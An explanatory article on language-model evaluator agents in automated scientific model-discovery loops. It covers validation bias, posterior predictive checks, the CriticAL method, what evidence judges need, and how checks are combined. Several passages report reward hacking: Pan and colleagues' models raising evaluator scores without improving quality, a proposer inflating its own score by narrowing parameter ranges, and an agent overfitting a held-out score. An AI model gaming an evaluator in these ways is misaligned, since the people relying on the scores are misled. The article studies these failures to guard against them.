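# Evaluation agents in feedback loops: how a second model judges proposals, and how its errors can reinforce themselves

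## What an evaluation agent does and how its verdict enters the loop

An evaluation agent is a language model that judges what another model has produced. Engineers use such agents in automated searches for equations, computer programs, designs and texts. The agent judges each batch of proposals, and its judgments shape the next batch. A wrong judgment can therefore change what the system tries afterwards, as well as misgrade one item.

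An example from ecology shows the parts of such a loop. Predator and prey numbers often rise and fall in linked cycles, which textbooks describe with a pair of formulas, the Lotka-Volterra equations. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) simulated data from a slightly altered version of these equations, so that the textbook pair no longer fitted well, and had a language model look for equations that fitted better. In each of four rounds, the model wrote twelve sets of equations as code. Ordinary numerical software fitted the free constants in each set and measured the prediction error. A critic model then read the best programs, their errors and their predictions, and wrote a note on what to try next.

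In one version of the experiment the instructions also asked for equations that an ecology expert could interpret. The imagined expert had suggested a particular idea: a predator needs time to handle each catch, so kills level off when prey are plentiful. One program from that version describes the prey like this:

db/dt = αb − βbc / (1 + h(b)·b)

Here b is the number of prey, c the number of predators, and h(b) a small neural network that estimates handling time from the density of prey. Without the expert's condition, the search produced this instead:

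db/dt = αb − βbc + 0.02·N(b, c)

N is a neural network that adds whatever correction seems necessary to fit the data. Both versions predicted unseen data better than the textbook equations did. But an ecologist can question whether handling time really depends on prey density in the way the handling-time version describes, while N contains no explicit biological hypothesis for her to question.

Li and colleagues put the expert's condition into the instructions for the search. Other systems also give such conditions to the evaluator. In *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024), for example, language models design digital twins, computer models that imitate how a real system changes over time, and an "evaluation agent" considers both each model's error and what the experts asked for.

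### The terms

A *candidate* is one proposal to be judged, here one set of equations. The *proposer* is the model that produces candidates. Papers also call it the generator, author, actor, policy or modeling agent. The *evaluator*, also called the judge, critic or evaluation agent, is the model that judges candidates and may comment on them.

Evaluators work from data metrics and requirements. A *data metric* is a number that software computes from data without using a language model's judgment, such as prediction error. A *requirement* is a condition that experts state in words, such as "interpretable" or "biologically plausible". A model's *context* is the text it is given when it answers, including earlier rounds if the system provides them.

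The proposer and evaluator can be the same model. Li and colleagues describe one language model that alternates between the two roles under different instructions. They ran the proposer with some randomness so that its twelve proposals would differ, and the evaluator with none.

### Training, validation and test data

Equations with enough free constants can fit almost any data, including the noise, so a low error on the data used for fitting proves little. Researchers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the constants in each candidate set of equations to the *training data*, then choose among the candidates by their error on the *validation data*, called the *validation loss*. They use the *test data* only to evaluate the final choice.

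The third part is needed even though the validation data are already new to each candidate, because some of the 48 candidates will do well on them partly by luck, and picking the lowest loss favours those candidates.

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied searches for data-processing pipelines that classify rows in a table. They scored all 96 possible pipelines in advance. During a search, the language model saw only validation scores. The researchers kept the test scores hidden from it and used them to grade the pipeline that the search returned.

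*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) shows what can happen without that last barrier. The system has no evaluator model. A coding agent writes a statistical model, receives its score on held-out data, and keeps or reverts the change, for up to twenty rounds. File permissions stopped the agent from reading the held-out data, but it received the score every round. On one simulated dataset, the best model scored 1.401 and the true process that generated the data scored 1.404, where lower is better. No model can predict better than the true process in the long run, so the small advantage probably came from chance features of that sample. On another dataset, the agent added a bend to a straight-line relationship, and the score improved. Dürr calls these results mild overfitting and attaches no statistical meaning to the margins, which is fair. Still, the held-out data became validation data as soon as their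 score began to guide the search.

### Box's loop

The cycle of proposing and criticising is much older than language models. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, described how a statistician arrives at a useful model. He starts with a tentative model and analyses the data as if the model were true, then "quickly switches his attitude from that of sponsor to that of critic". As critic he examines the residuals, the differences between what the model predicts and what he observed. A pattern in the residuals points to something the model has left out, so he changes the model and repeats the process.

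Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, named this process Box's loop and traced it to work that Box and Hunter published in 1962. In Blei's version, the steps are to build a model, infer its hidden quantities from data, criticise it and revise it. He recommended the loop as a way for domain experts and modelers to work together, because it separates assumptions, computation and criticism.

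Box also saw how the criticism could fail. If a model makes no allowance for outliers, the freak observations that accidents produce, the fitting procedure will choose constants that make the residuals look as much like harmless noise as possible. This hides the fault from the critic, who inspects those residuals. Box proposed building protection into the model from the start wherever a fault would be dangerous and hard to detect. This requires statisticians to have an ability "to worry about the right things", which he said they had not always shown.

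Earlier software had already automated part of the loop. The Automatic Statistician, for example, searched for time series models by itself, but human experts first had to define a small language of model parts and the rules for combining them. Li and colleagues could drop that step by using a language model as the proposer. It writes a program in a general-purpose language, and standard software fits it. Software had also long computed residuals and scores, but a person had to interpret them and decide what to do. A language model now writes that interpretation as the critic. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses an adapted form of this arrangement as a baseline for a newer method.

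Language models bring knowledge of the subject into the loop, and that knowledge can mislead them. Li and colleagues gave their system counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. When the data were labelled as falcon counts, the system chose a logistic growth curve, a standard description of a growing population, which cannot fit the decline at the start of the record. On a simulated version of the dataset, removing the labels led the system to choose a plain polynomial and raised its score from −179 to −136, near the −130 of a human expert's model. With the labels in place, three rounds of criticism had not corrected the choice.

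### Three ways a verdict acts

An evaluator's verdict can reach later proposals by three routes, and much of what follows about errors depends on which one a system uses.

**Selection** uses a score to decide which candidates survive. Survivors often return as examples in the proposer's context, so selection also influences later proposals. The score doesn't have to come from a language model. Li and colleagues selected candidates by a data metric and used the critic only for its notes.

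The evaluator's written feedback enters the proposer's context, where the proposer can use it to write its next candidates. As *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) points out, this doesn't change the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The feedback stops affecting the model once the context is cleared.

When the evaluator's score is used as a training reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the proposer's weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. These changes remain after the context is gone. Li and colleagues left this kind of training to future work, so their loop did not change the proposer's weights.

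The effects of a single wrong verdict can be traced through each route. For example, the evaluator might wrongly classify the handling-time term in the prey equation as an arbitrary adjustment with no biological meaning and mark the candidate down.

Under selection, the search loses that candidate. This may matter a lot if it was the best of the twelve, but the other eleven are unaffected, and the proposer can still write a similar term in the next round. The evaluator can repeat its mistake only if it is given another good candidate.

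As written feedback, the same verdict becomes an instruction such as "remove the saturation term". The proposer has that instruction in its context when it writes all twelve candidates for the next round, and perhaps none of them will include handling time. If none does, no evaluator can select that idea. The error can also persist from round to round, because some loops build each note on the last one. Li and colleagues tried a variant in which the critic revised its previous note by adding and deleting hypotheses.

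When the verdict is used as a training reward, it makes the proposer less likely to write such terms. A user who later asks for a model of fish stocks in a fresh context, with no evaluator present, may get equations without saturation and find no note that explains the omission or that could be deleted to fix it. To correct the problem, someone has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy of its weights.

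Du and colleagues measured part of the difference between selection and feedback. They observe that a weak proposal receives a score and drops out, while a critique usually receives no score but influences every later proposal. They compared searches guided by a language model with searches that picked pipelines at random, giving both the same number of tries. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, guided search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03 on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the worst case, guided search reached 0.68 and random search 0.93. Even an ideal guide that chose the best available pipeline every time would have gained less than 0.01.

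In the experiment, a single response contained both the assessment and the choice of the next pipeline, so the loss cannot be attributed to the critique alone. The loss also nearly disappeared on the three datasets where Du and colleagues increased the number of available pipelines from 96 to 250 and the number of rounds from 8 to 20. Most stronger models performed close to random search or slightly better.

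In a further test, more relevant to the handling-time example, the researchers deliberately corrupted the guidance. Random errors did almost no harm, because the search kept its best result so far and a random suggestion amounted to ordinary exploration. Errors that consistently pointed the wrong way wasted rounds of the search. An evaluator with a consistent bias against saturation terms makes this second kind of error.

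### Why use a model as evaluator, and what its score stands for

The usual reason to use an evaluation agent despite these risks, rather than ask the ecologist, is cost. *DeepCritic* (2025) argues that human feedback will become too expensive and too difficult to collect as language models improve, and proposes model critics as a way to continue supervision. Speed also matters, because each round of the predator-prey search had to wait for the verdict on the previous one, and a single run produced 48 sets of equations. Few ecologists would be willing to judge them all, let alone do the same for the repeat runs.

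A language model is cheaper and faster than asking a person, and a formula is cheaper and faster still, but some requirements have no formula. Li and colleagues give the example that ecologists should find a model plausible, which is hard to compute. A language model can at least read the equations together with that requirement and return an answer.

Where a formal specification exists, an exact checker makes a stronger critic. In *UPPAAi* (2026), a language model writes formal models of systems whose correctness depends on timing. The program UPPAAL checks them and can explore every behaviour they allow. Its verdicts about the formal models are reliable, but the language model also writes the properties to check, so whether the models and properties match the real system is still a matter of judgment.

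An evaluator's score on a requirement estimates what an ecologist would conclude, usually without an ecologist to confirm it. Even the predator-prey study has firmer evidence for accuracy than for interpretability. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on test data, but supported interpretability with their own reading of sample programs.

*Reward hacking* means raising the evaluator's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A model can do this without intent and without any change to its weights. Pan and colleagues observed it in essays that a model revised using only written feedback.

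A *shared error* is a mistake that the proposer and evaluator, or several evaluators, make on the same item. Pan and colleagues suspect that using one model as both proposer and evaluator encourages such errors, because both roles rely on the same shortcuts.

Scores from inside the loop cannot by themselves reveal score hacking or shared errors, because a hacked score looks like progress and the evaluator does not flag an error it shares with the model making the proposals. Detecting these problems requires an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the loop, such as an exact test, an experiment or a human rating.

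## Scoring candidates on data and checking the evaluator's criticisms

The prediction error is the most dependable part of a verdict because anyone can recompute it. But a candidate with a small error may still describe the wrong mechanism, as in the predator-prey search.

When Li and colleagues simulated their data, they left the prey equation in its textbook form. They changed only the predator equation:

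dc/dt = −γc + δb·c^0.95

This equation has c^0.95 where the textbook has c, so each predator gains slightly less from the same prey when predators are numerous. The handling-time program instead makes each predator gain less when *prey* are numerous. The simulation contained no handling time, yet the programs from that version of the search predicted the continuation of the series better than the textbook equations did.

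This can happen because predators and prey rise and fall in a regular order, so a limit tied to one can stand in for a limit tied to the other. An experiment could distinguish the two limits by putting ten times as many predators among the same number of prey. The gain per predator would at first fall by about 11% in the simulated world (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), but would not change under the handling-time program.

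Predicting new experiments is therefore a harder test than predicting more of the same series. Kevin Murphy grades models this way in *Model Discovery Agent*. He does not claim to recover a unique mechanism, because different mechanisms can give similar predictions even for new experiments. In one of his simulated enzyme reactions, the rate depended on enzyme, substrate, inhibitor and temperature. After 15 observations, his system had settled on the true formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors, for a second substrate, the reaction product and acidity. This formula still passed the benchmark's accuracy test, with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05.

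### Choices inside a data metric

A single error figure can also hide where a model fails. If prey number in the thousands and predators in the tens, a raw squared error mostly reflects errors in the prey predictions, and a candidate can score well with a useless predator equation. Calculating the error separately for each component reveals this, but combining the errors into one score again requires someone to decide how much weight each gets.

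Murphy had to make such decisions for simulated nerve cells. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so a nearly perfect model that fires a fraction of a millisecond late can be wrong by 100 millivolts at that moment. He therefore scored models on six summary features, such as the number of impulses and the lowest voltage. Before averaging the errors, he divided each by a fixed scale, which he calls a convention: 3 for impulse counts, 12 millivolts for the lowest voltage and 8 millivolts for the final level. Four of the six features come from impulse counts because he wanted the score to favour models that get the counts right.

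Ignoring noise can also make a score err consistently, even when no language model is involved. Murphy compared two explanations of a cell's behaviour, one with an extra electric current and one without. The ion channels in a cell open and close at random, and this noise is stronger in cells with fewer channels. A score that ignored the noise favoured the wrong explanation, with confidence, once the number of channels fell below about 1,000. A score that simulated the noise favoured the right one throughout.

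Many metrics also include a penalty for complexity, to discourage fitting the noise. Murphy's enzyme experiments used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = N·ln(RSS/N) + C·ln N

N is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors after scaling for noise, and C the number of fitted constants. A lower BIC is better. With 25 observations, one more constant adds ln 25 ≈ 3.2, so it has to reduce RSS by more than about 12% to lower the BIC. With 1,000 observations, a reduction of about 0.7% is enough. A neural network with hundreds of weights, like the correction N(b, c) in the predator-prey search, therefore gets a very large penalty. But BIC only counts constants, so it doesn't favor those that an ecologist could measure in the field.

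### Why the winner looks better than it is

Part of the lead of the candidate with the best validation score is due to luck, and we can calculate how much. Suppose 16 candidates each have a true score of 0.80, where higher is better, and each measured score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s = 0.02.

The winner has the largest of the 16 errors. The chance that all 16 stay below z standard deviations is Φ(z)^16, where Φ(z) is the chance for a single error. This equals one half when Φ(z) ≈ 0.958, or z ≈ 1.72, so half the time the largest error is above 1.72 s. Its average is slightly higher, about 1.77 s, because very lucky draws pull it up. The winner will therefore score about 0.835 on average while being no better than the rest.

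The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56 s for two to 1.63 s for 12, about 2.2 s for 48 and 3.2 s for 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to any score that guides a search.

In practice the bias is often smaller than these figures, because candidates scored on the same data share part of their error. If the validation sample is easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. If the errors have correlation ρ, the bias for 16 candidates falls to 1.77·s·√(1−ρ), so a ρ of 0.75 halves it. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias. If the true scores follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread as the noise, the winner appears about 2.5 s better than the average candidate, and half of that lead is real.

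A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate. The winner was lucky on the validation data, but that luck doesn't affect its error on the test data, which averages zero, so its expected test score is 0.80. The single test result is still noisy.

This works only while the test score has no influence on the choice. If the researchers dislike the result, then rerun the search and test each new winner until they can report the best of 16 test scores, they are selecting the luckiest test error, and the bias of 1.77 standard deviations returns. Access to the scores alone is enough to cause this bias, as in Dürr's twenty-round loop. Recording a test score every round is harmless if no person or program acts on it until the end.

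### Posterior predictive checks

A score ranks the candidates but doesn't show what the best one still gets wrong. A *posterior predictive check* tests for specific faults. Software simulates many datasets from the fitted model, computes a summary of each, and compares these values with the same summary of the real data. The check is called "posterior" because the simulations draw the model's constants from the range of values that remain credible after fitting.

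In an invented example, an ecologist counts foxes at ten sites and finds 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 6, 2, 3, 0 and 3. A Poisson model treats the counts as random scatter around one common rate. Fitting the model sets that rate close to the average count of 2. Datasets simulated from the fitted model therefore also have averages near 2, so a check on the average finds nothing wrong.

The variance is more informative. In a Poisson model it should roughly equal the mean, but in these counts it is 4.89, a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.44. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 simulated datasets have a ratio at least that high. The *p-value*, the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real data, is then 0.01. The foxes are more clustered than the model predicts, perhaps because some sites have dens nearby, so the ecologist has a specific fault to fix.

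The choice of summary decides what a check can find. The fitting itself can also hide a fault, as Box warned about outliers.

Li and colleagues gave their critic the material for an informal check of this kind. In their system, BoxLM (February 2024), GPT-4 wrote *probabilistic programs*, code that describes how data could arise, including the role of chance. Standard software can both fit such a program and simulate data from it. The critic received the mean and variance of the simulated predictions to compare with the real data. Li and colleagues had chosen these summaries in advance and considered them sufficient for their one-dimensional datasets, but they let the critic decide whether a difference was large enough to mention.

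BoxLM's programs matched those of human experts in 9 of 12 comparisons. The score came from leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the software predicts each observation from all the others and sums the log probabilities the model gave to the observed values. Li and colleagues counted a difference only if it exceeded four standard errors, which makes a match fairly easy. Most of the datasets were also very small, with eight schools, twelve hospitals or 27 dugongs (sea mammals), and few models can be told apart on so little data. Two of the three clear losses came on the falcon counts and their simulated version, where the record spans 40 years.

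### Testing the criticism itself

A language model asked to find faults will usually find some. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, a follow-up from November of that year, addressed this by making each criticism pass a statistical test. The evaluator reads a description of the dataset and the program of the fitted model. It sees neither the data nor the predictions. It then writes a summary statistic as a short Python function that might expose a weakness. Code runs the function on the real data and on m simulated datasets and computes

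p = (number of simulated datasets with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)) / m

where T is the statistic. If p is small enough, a language model turns the result into a written note for whoever revises the model. As the formula stands, only unusually high values count against the model, so the evaluator also has to write the function in the right direction.

The evaluator usually proposed 24 statistics per model, which brings back the problem of picking the most extreme of many noisy numbers. If a model has no faults and the 24 tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The ecologist's p-value of 0.01 would become 0.24, so her criticism would fail, though it would have passed if she had planned only that one test.

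Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with a plain language-model critic on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The true radon level depended on uranium in the ground and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. They added two irrelevant columns with believable names, county and soil, and started from a model that used only uranium. The plain critic received more information than CriticAL's evaluator, including the data and the predictions.

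Each method produced 20 criticisms. The significance test removed 15 of CriticAL's. Four of the remaining five correctly pointed to the floor, and the fifth correctly noted that the model missed the range of radon values, without identifying the cause. The plain critic gave general advice to expand the model, and the language model that carried out the revisions often responded by adding every available column, relevant or not. It did much the same in response to CriticAL's fifth criticism.

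A separate experiment measured how often CriticAL criticised a model with nothing wrong. In the control cases, the simulations came from the same model that had generated the data, so any criticism was false. In the other cases, they came from a model with a known defect, such as a Gaussian used for data with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces. The experiment used six combinations of model and data, with 20 new datasets for each. The rate of false criticism stayed close to the chosen threshold, so at a threshold of 5%, CriticAL wrongly criticised the model in roughly 5% of controls. That estimate rests on few cases, because only the controls among the 120 datasets count towards it.

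This experiment compared CriticAL with a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and variance. CriticAL found more real defects at every false-alarm rate because its evaluator chose statistics to suit the model. For the Gaussian model, it proposed kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. The experiment gives no rate of false criticism for the plain critic, so the radon case is the only direct evidence that testing a language model's criticisms reduces false ones.

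Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare criticisms of 36 real pairs of models and datasets. These judges preferred CriticAL's criticisms to the plain critic's in about 97% of cases for transparency and 76% for usefulness in revising the model. Three doctoral students trained in statistics judged ten of the pairs. The language models' choices matched the students' in every case on transparency and in 80% or 90% of cases on usefulness. These preferences concern how a criticism reads, so they don't show whether it is correct.

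The effect on later models looks large. The revised model beat the original by more than one standard error on 94% of datasets and by more than two on 82%. But Li and colleagues reported the best revision for each dataset, chosen from three runs for each of up to 24 statistics. Leave-one-out scoring protects against a model that fits noise, but not against choosing whichever of several models scored best by chance.

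In a rough calculation where 24 revisions are no better than the original and have independent errors, the best revision still scores more than one standard error above the original 98% of the time, and more than two above it 42% of the time. With 72 independent revisions, the second figure rises to 81%, almost exactly the reported result. The actual revisions were far from independent, however. The three runs were near copies of each other, the system revised only in response to significant criticisms, and all the scores came from the same data. Much of the improvement is probably real, but measuring how much would require fresh test data.

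In another comparison, a critic that was given only the program, with no data or tests, produced the better model on 29% of datasets, compared with 59% for CriticAL, so some of the value of criticism evidently comes from reading the code.

The significance test can only reject criticisms that the evaluator has proposed; it can't add ones the evaluator missed. In one case, a model predicted negative values for a quantity that is never negative. CriticAL sometimes gave poor advice on such problems because its evaluator had not seen the model's predictions. A p-value is also a poor measure of how important a discrepancy is, because it depends on sample size. The test may miss a serious discrepancy when there are only ten fox counts, and it will flag a trivial one if there is enough data.

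### Taking the language model out of the judgment

*Model Discovery Agent* gives the language model an even smaller role, which is to propose formulas at the start and again when the current ones fit badly. Numerical software does everything else. It fits the constants, weighs the candidates, decides whether they are adequate and picks the next experiment, preferring one for which the candidates predict different results.

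When a system chooses new experiments, each result can serve once as a fresh test, if the system scores its existing prediction before adding the result to its data. Murphy's general algorithm works this way. He labels checks against the same result after refitting as no longer independent. In the enzyme runs, however, the system decided whether to ask for new formulas from its errors on data it had already fitted, so a surprising result could take an extra round to have an effect.

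The proposer can still influence its own score. In some versions, the language model sets the allowed range for each constant after seeing the data, and the score averages the fit over that range. If the model narrows a range from 0–100 to 0–10 around the best value, the average rises about tenfold, although the predictions barely change. Murphy points out this weakness and suggests fixing the ranges in advance or judging new ones only on later data. The weights also compare only how well the formulas in the pool are supported, so a formula can have a weight of 99% even if the true one is missing.

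Murphy compared his system with Box's Apprentice, an earlier agent that he reimplemented. Box's Apprentice keeps one model at a time, puts a critique of the residuals into the language model's context, and lets the language model choose the next experiment. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7 on seven small scientific problems. Murphy's system predicted as well or better on five of them. Its advantage was very large on a simulated spread of infection, modest on dugong growth, and within the noise on a survival problem. The systems were about equal on the other two of the five.

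One of those two involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, with six students, six questions and only eight observed answers. Both systems got worse as they collected more data. They finished with an average squared error of about 0.27, while always guessing the overall success rate would have given about 0.22.

These results do not isolate the effect of removing the language-model critic, because Murphy's system also averages over several models and chooses different experiments, and either could explain its lead. Murphy describes two other systems from 2026, auto-psych and AutoCog, that score psychological theories by how well they predict human behaviour. Two other recent systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, propose biomedical hypotheses and rank them in tournaments judged by language models.

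### Which requirements can become tests

An expert's requirement can become a test if a program can check it using the model's code or output. Some of these tests need no data. To check that populations never become negative, software can run the equations from many starting points and look for values below zero. To check that kills per predator level off when prey are plentiful, it can increase the prey and measure the slope. Other requirements involve comparing the model with observations, such as "the model should reproduce the clustering between sites" or "basement readings should vary more than readings upstairs". These suit a posterior predictive check if the model can generate data.

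Some requirements are testable in principle but not with the data at hand. Changing the number of predators could show whether handling time or crowding among predators limits the kills, but the ecologist may never be able to do that with wild animals.

"Interpretable" and "biologically plausible" are harder to score, because they concern what the terms in an equation mean to someone who knows the field. A program can count constants or measure the length of a formula, but short formulas can be meaningless. For the enzyme reaction with the inhibitor, a competing system in Murphy's study produced a short product of powers in which the rate grew with temperature to the power 25.8, multiplied by a constant of about 10^−69. That formula predicted badly, so scoring it on data would have ruled it out, but if it had predicted well, someone would have had to read it to see that it made no chemical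 sense.

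## Turning expert requirements into verdicts

If an ecologist asks for an "interpretable" model without saying what would count as a failure, the evaluator has to choose its own definition, and it may choose a different one for each candidate. Engineers therefore split the requirement into smaller checks, decide what evidence each check needs, choose a scale for the answers and combine the answers into a verdict. A choice at any of these steps can change which candidate is kept.

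### Splitting the requirement

Take the two programs from the predator-prey search. One slows the killing with a handling-time network, h(b), and the other adds a correction network, N(b, c). The ecologist might split "interpretable" into four checks:

| Check | Evidence needed | Handling-time program | Correction program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every term stands for a process an ecologist can name | The equation and a definition of each symbol | Yes | No |
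| Every constant can be measured in the field | The equation and a list of what field workers can measure | No | No |
| Once prey reach zero, they stay at zero | A run of the code with b = 0 | Yes | Only if N(0, c) happens to be zero |
| The equation has at most three terms | The code | Yes | Yes |

A program can settle the last two checks, but the first two still need a reader, who now has a narrower question to answer. Handling time is a familiar process, so the first program passes the first check. It fails the second because the weights inside h(b) don't correspond to anything measurable. The ecologist may object that she doesn't mind a network there, as long as she can plot h(b) against prey density. In that case the second check was too strict, and she can rewrite it before the search starts.

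Splitting the judgment into separate questions can also miss errors that involve more than one term. An equation might include crowding among predators twice, under two different names, and every term would still pass the first check. One question about the equation as a whole is therefore worth keeping.

### Giving the evaluator the evidence

An evaluator can't check a constant against a list of measurable quantities if it never receives the list. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied this problem at the company Hosho in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave one judge the same instructions twice, once with the material an answer had to comply with and once without it.

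In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

In a larger test, Kumar and colleagues used 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the document affected the scores more than the choice of judge did, even though the judges' prices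 differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

Whether the source helps a judge find more errors is less certain. In 400 answers with 562 errors marked by people, the judge found 366 errors without the source passages and 514 with them. That count relied on a small language model to decide whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on overlap with the quoted text, the judge got credit for 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them. Without the passages, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes often included errors it hadn't identified.

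When the judge had access to the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in news summaries, down from 80% without it. The share of errors it found also fell slightly. In a separate test on question answering, stating the requirements removed more false alarms than any other change to the judge's input.

Showing the judge a good human-written summary beside the article made its verdicts worse, and it flagged 70% of correct sentences. A good summary leaves out many true facts, and the judge seems to have treated a fact's absence from the summary as evidence against the sentence stating it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Ecological models are more like summaries, because many different equations can be acceptable. An evaluator given the textbook equations as a model answer might mark down the handling-time term simply because they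 lack it.

Kumar and colleagues also let a writing model revise its 1,080 answers on the judge's advice. The answers had to meet constraints, such as length and format, that a program could check. They met 84% of the constraints before revision, 87% after a bare request to revise, 70% after advice from a judge that had seen only the answers, and 88% after advice from a judge that had seen the instructions. In a later run on 300 of the answers, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, and its advice still lowered the share met by 8 percentage points. An evaluator that knows the ecologist wants a predator-prey model but hasn't seen her list of checks is in a similar position.

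Kumar and colleagues also used a theory from cybernetics to explain why judges need this material, but most of the numerical predictions they drew from it failed. Their measurements support these conclusions better than the theory does.

When the candidate is a whole software project, the evaluator has to find the evidence itself. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an early evaluator of this kind. They also wrote DevAI, a collection of 55 AI software development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task requires a script that hides text in images, then high-resolution images in a named folder, then images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before it, so a project that fails the first gets no credit for the rest when the score accounts for dependencies.

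The evaluator maps the project's files, finds the ones relevant to a requirement, reads them and decides whether the project meets it. Zhuge and colleagues tested the evaluator on the work of three coding agents. It matched the consensus of three human experts on 84% to 90% of the requirements, compared with 60% to 84% for a plain language-model judge. The plain judge matched the experts most often on the agent that met the fewest requirements, where "no" was usually the right answer.

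The researchers tested the evaluator on one agent's work, adding its abilities one at a time. It agreed with the experts 65% of the time when it could only answer questions about requirements, 76% when it also had a map of the files, 82% when it could also read them, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones. The models are now old, but the gain came from better access to the work rather than a better model.

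The experts were not perfectly reliable either. Before they discussed their answers, pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

### Scores and comparisons

The evaluator can answer each check with yes or no, give a score, or pick the better of two candidates. A scale with more steps doesn't necessarily give finer judgments. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and when two answers to the same prompt were compared, their scores were tied two thirds of the time. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges built on Qwen models gave most mathematical solutions close to 10 out of 10, which makes them hard to rank.

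Comparisons avoid most of these ties. Landesberg had the same model judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice and direct comparisons achieved 61%, where 100% would mean always picking the better answer.

But comparisons can turn a difference in style into a preference. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had rated lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge then switched its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately. In another test, both answers in each pair followed all their formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scoring produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct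 comparison did so in 2% to 7%. These judges were fairly old open models with 3 to 72 billion weights.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes the same problem in two small OpenAI models. The average scores they gave two sets of answers did not differ significantly, yet they picked winners when asked to compare the answers. They often changed their pick when asked again.

These findings are compatible. A comparison pushes the judge to choose, which helps when there is a real difference, but when there is none, the choice has to depend on something irrelevant. Among pairs that had tied on separate scores, Landesberg's judge chose correctly 66% of the time when the true difference was small and 94% when it was large.

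Comparisons also require more judgments than separate scores. Twelve candidates need 12 scores but 66 comparisons, or 132 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first one. In a stricter test with four candidates per prompt, a full set of comparisons did worse than separate scores. A comparison also always produces a winner, even if no ecologist could interpret any of the twelve models. It therefore makes sense to use yes-or-no checks to decide which candidates are acceptable, and comparisons only to rank those.

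### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine several checks is to average them, but this gives more weight to the parts of the requirement that were split into more checks. Suppose the ecologist's four checks grow to ten. Two concern what the terms mean, and eight concern presentation, such as whether the code defines every symbol. The correction program passes all eight presentation checks and fails both checks on meaning, so it scores 0.8. The handling-time program passes one check on meaning and six on presentation, so it scores 0.7. The search therefore keeps the correction program, which the ecologist can't interpret. Presentation counts four times as much as meaning only because it was easier to divide into small questions.

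One solution is to make the essential checks a gate that every candidate must pass before it gets a score. Another is to multiply the parts together instead of adding them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimuVerity*, use both methods to grade engineering simulations that AI agents build in the program Simulink. Their evaluator contains no language model. Experts wrote simulation tests for each of 101 tasks. A candidate must first exist, run, and contain the required parts with the right connections. It then receives up to six scores from 0 to 100, which the evaluator combines as a weighted geometric mean. For an electric axle drive, the formula is

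S = (A · M)^0.25 · C^0.20 · (Q · R · D)^0.10

A stands for accuracy, Q for the quality of the output, M for whether the mechanism is right, C for control, R for robustness across operating conditions and D for the response to sudden changes. One candidate scored 100 on A, Q and D, 99.90 on R, 78.25 on M and 71.88 on C. The formula, a weighted geometric mean, gives 88.0, and an ordinary average with the same weights would give 88.9, so the choice between them makes little difference here. A control score of zero would have reduced the geometric mean to zero but the ordinary average only to about 75.

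One radar simulation scored zero on accuracy and robustness and received a total of zero, although a plain average of its five applicable scores would have been 29.

The geometric mean can make a search harder because it gives a candidate with one failed part the same zero as a candidate that fails everything. With yes-or-no checks, only candidates that pass every check score above zero, and in an early round there may be none. The loop then can't identify the candidate closest to passing unless it also keeps the result of each check.

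Zhang and colleagues recalculated their results using a plain average, an equally weighted geometric mean and the lowest score. The ranking of the six agents they tested stayed the same, except that the top two sometimes swapped places. But these rankings were based on averages over 101 tasks. When a search chooses between individual candidates, a single zero can decide the outcome.

### A search guided only by verdicts

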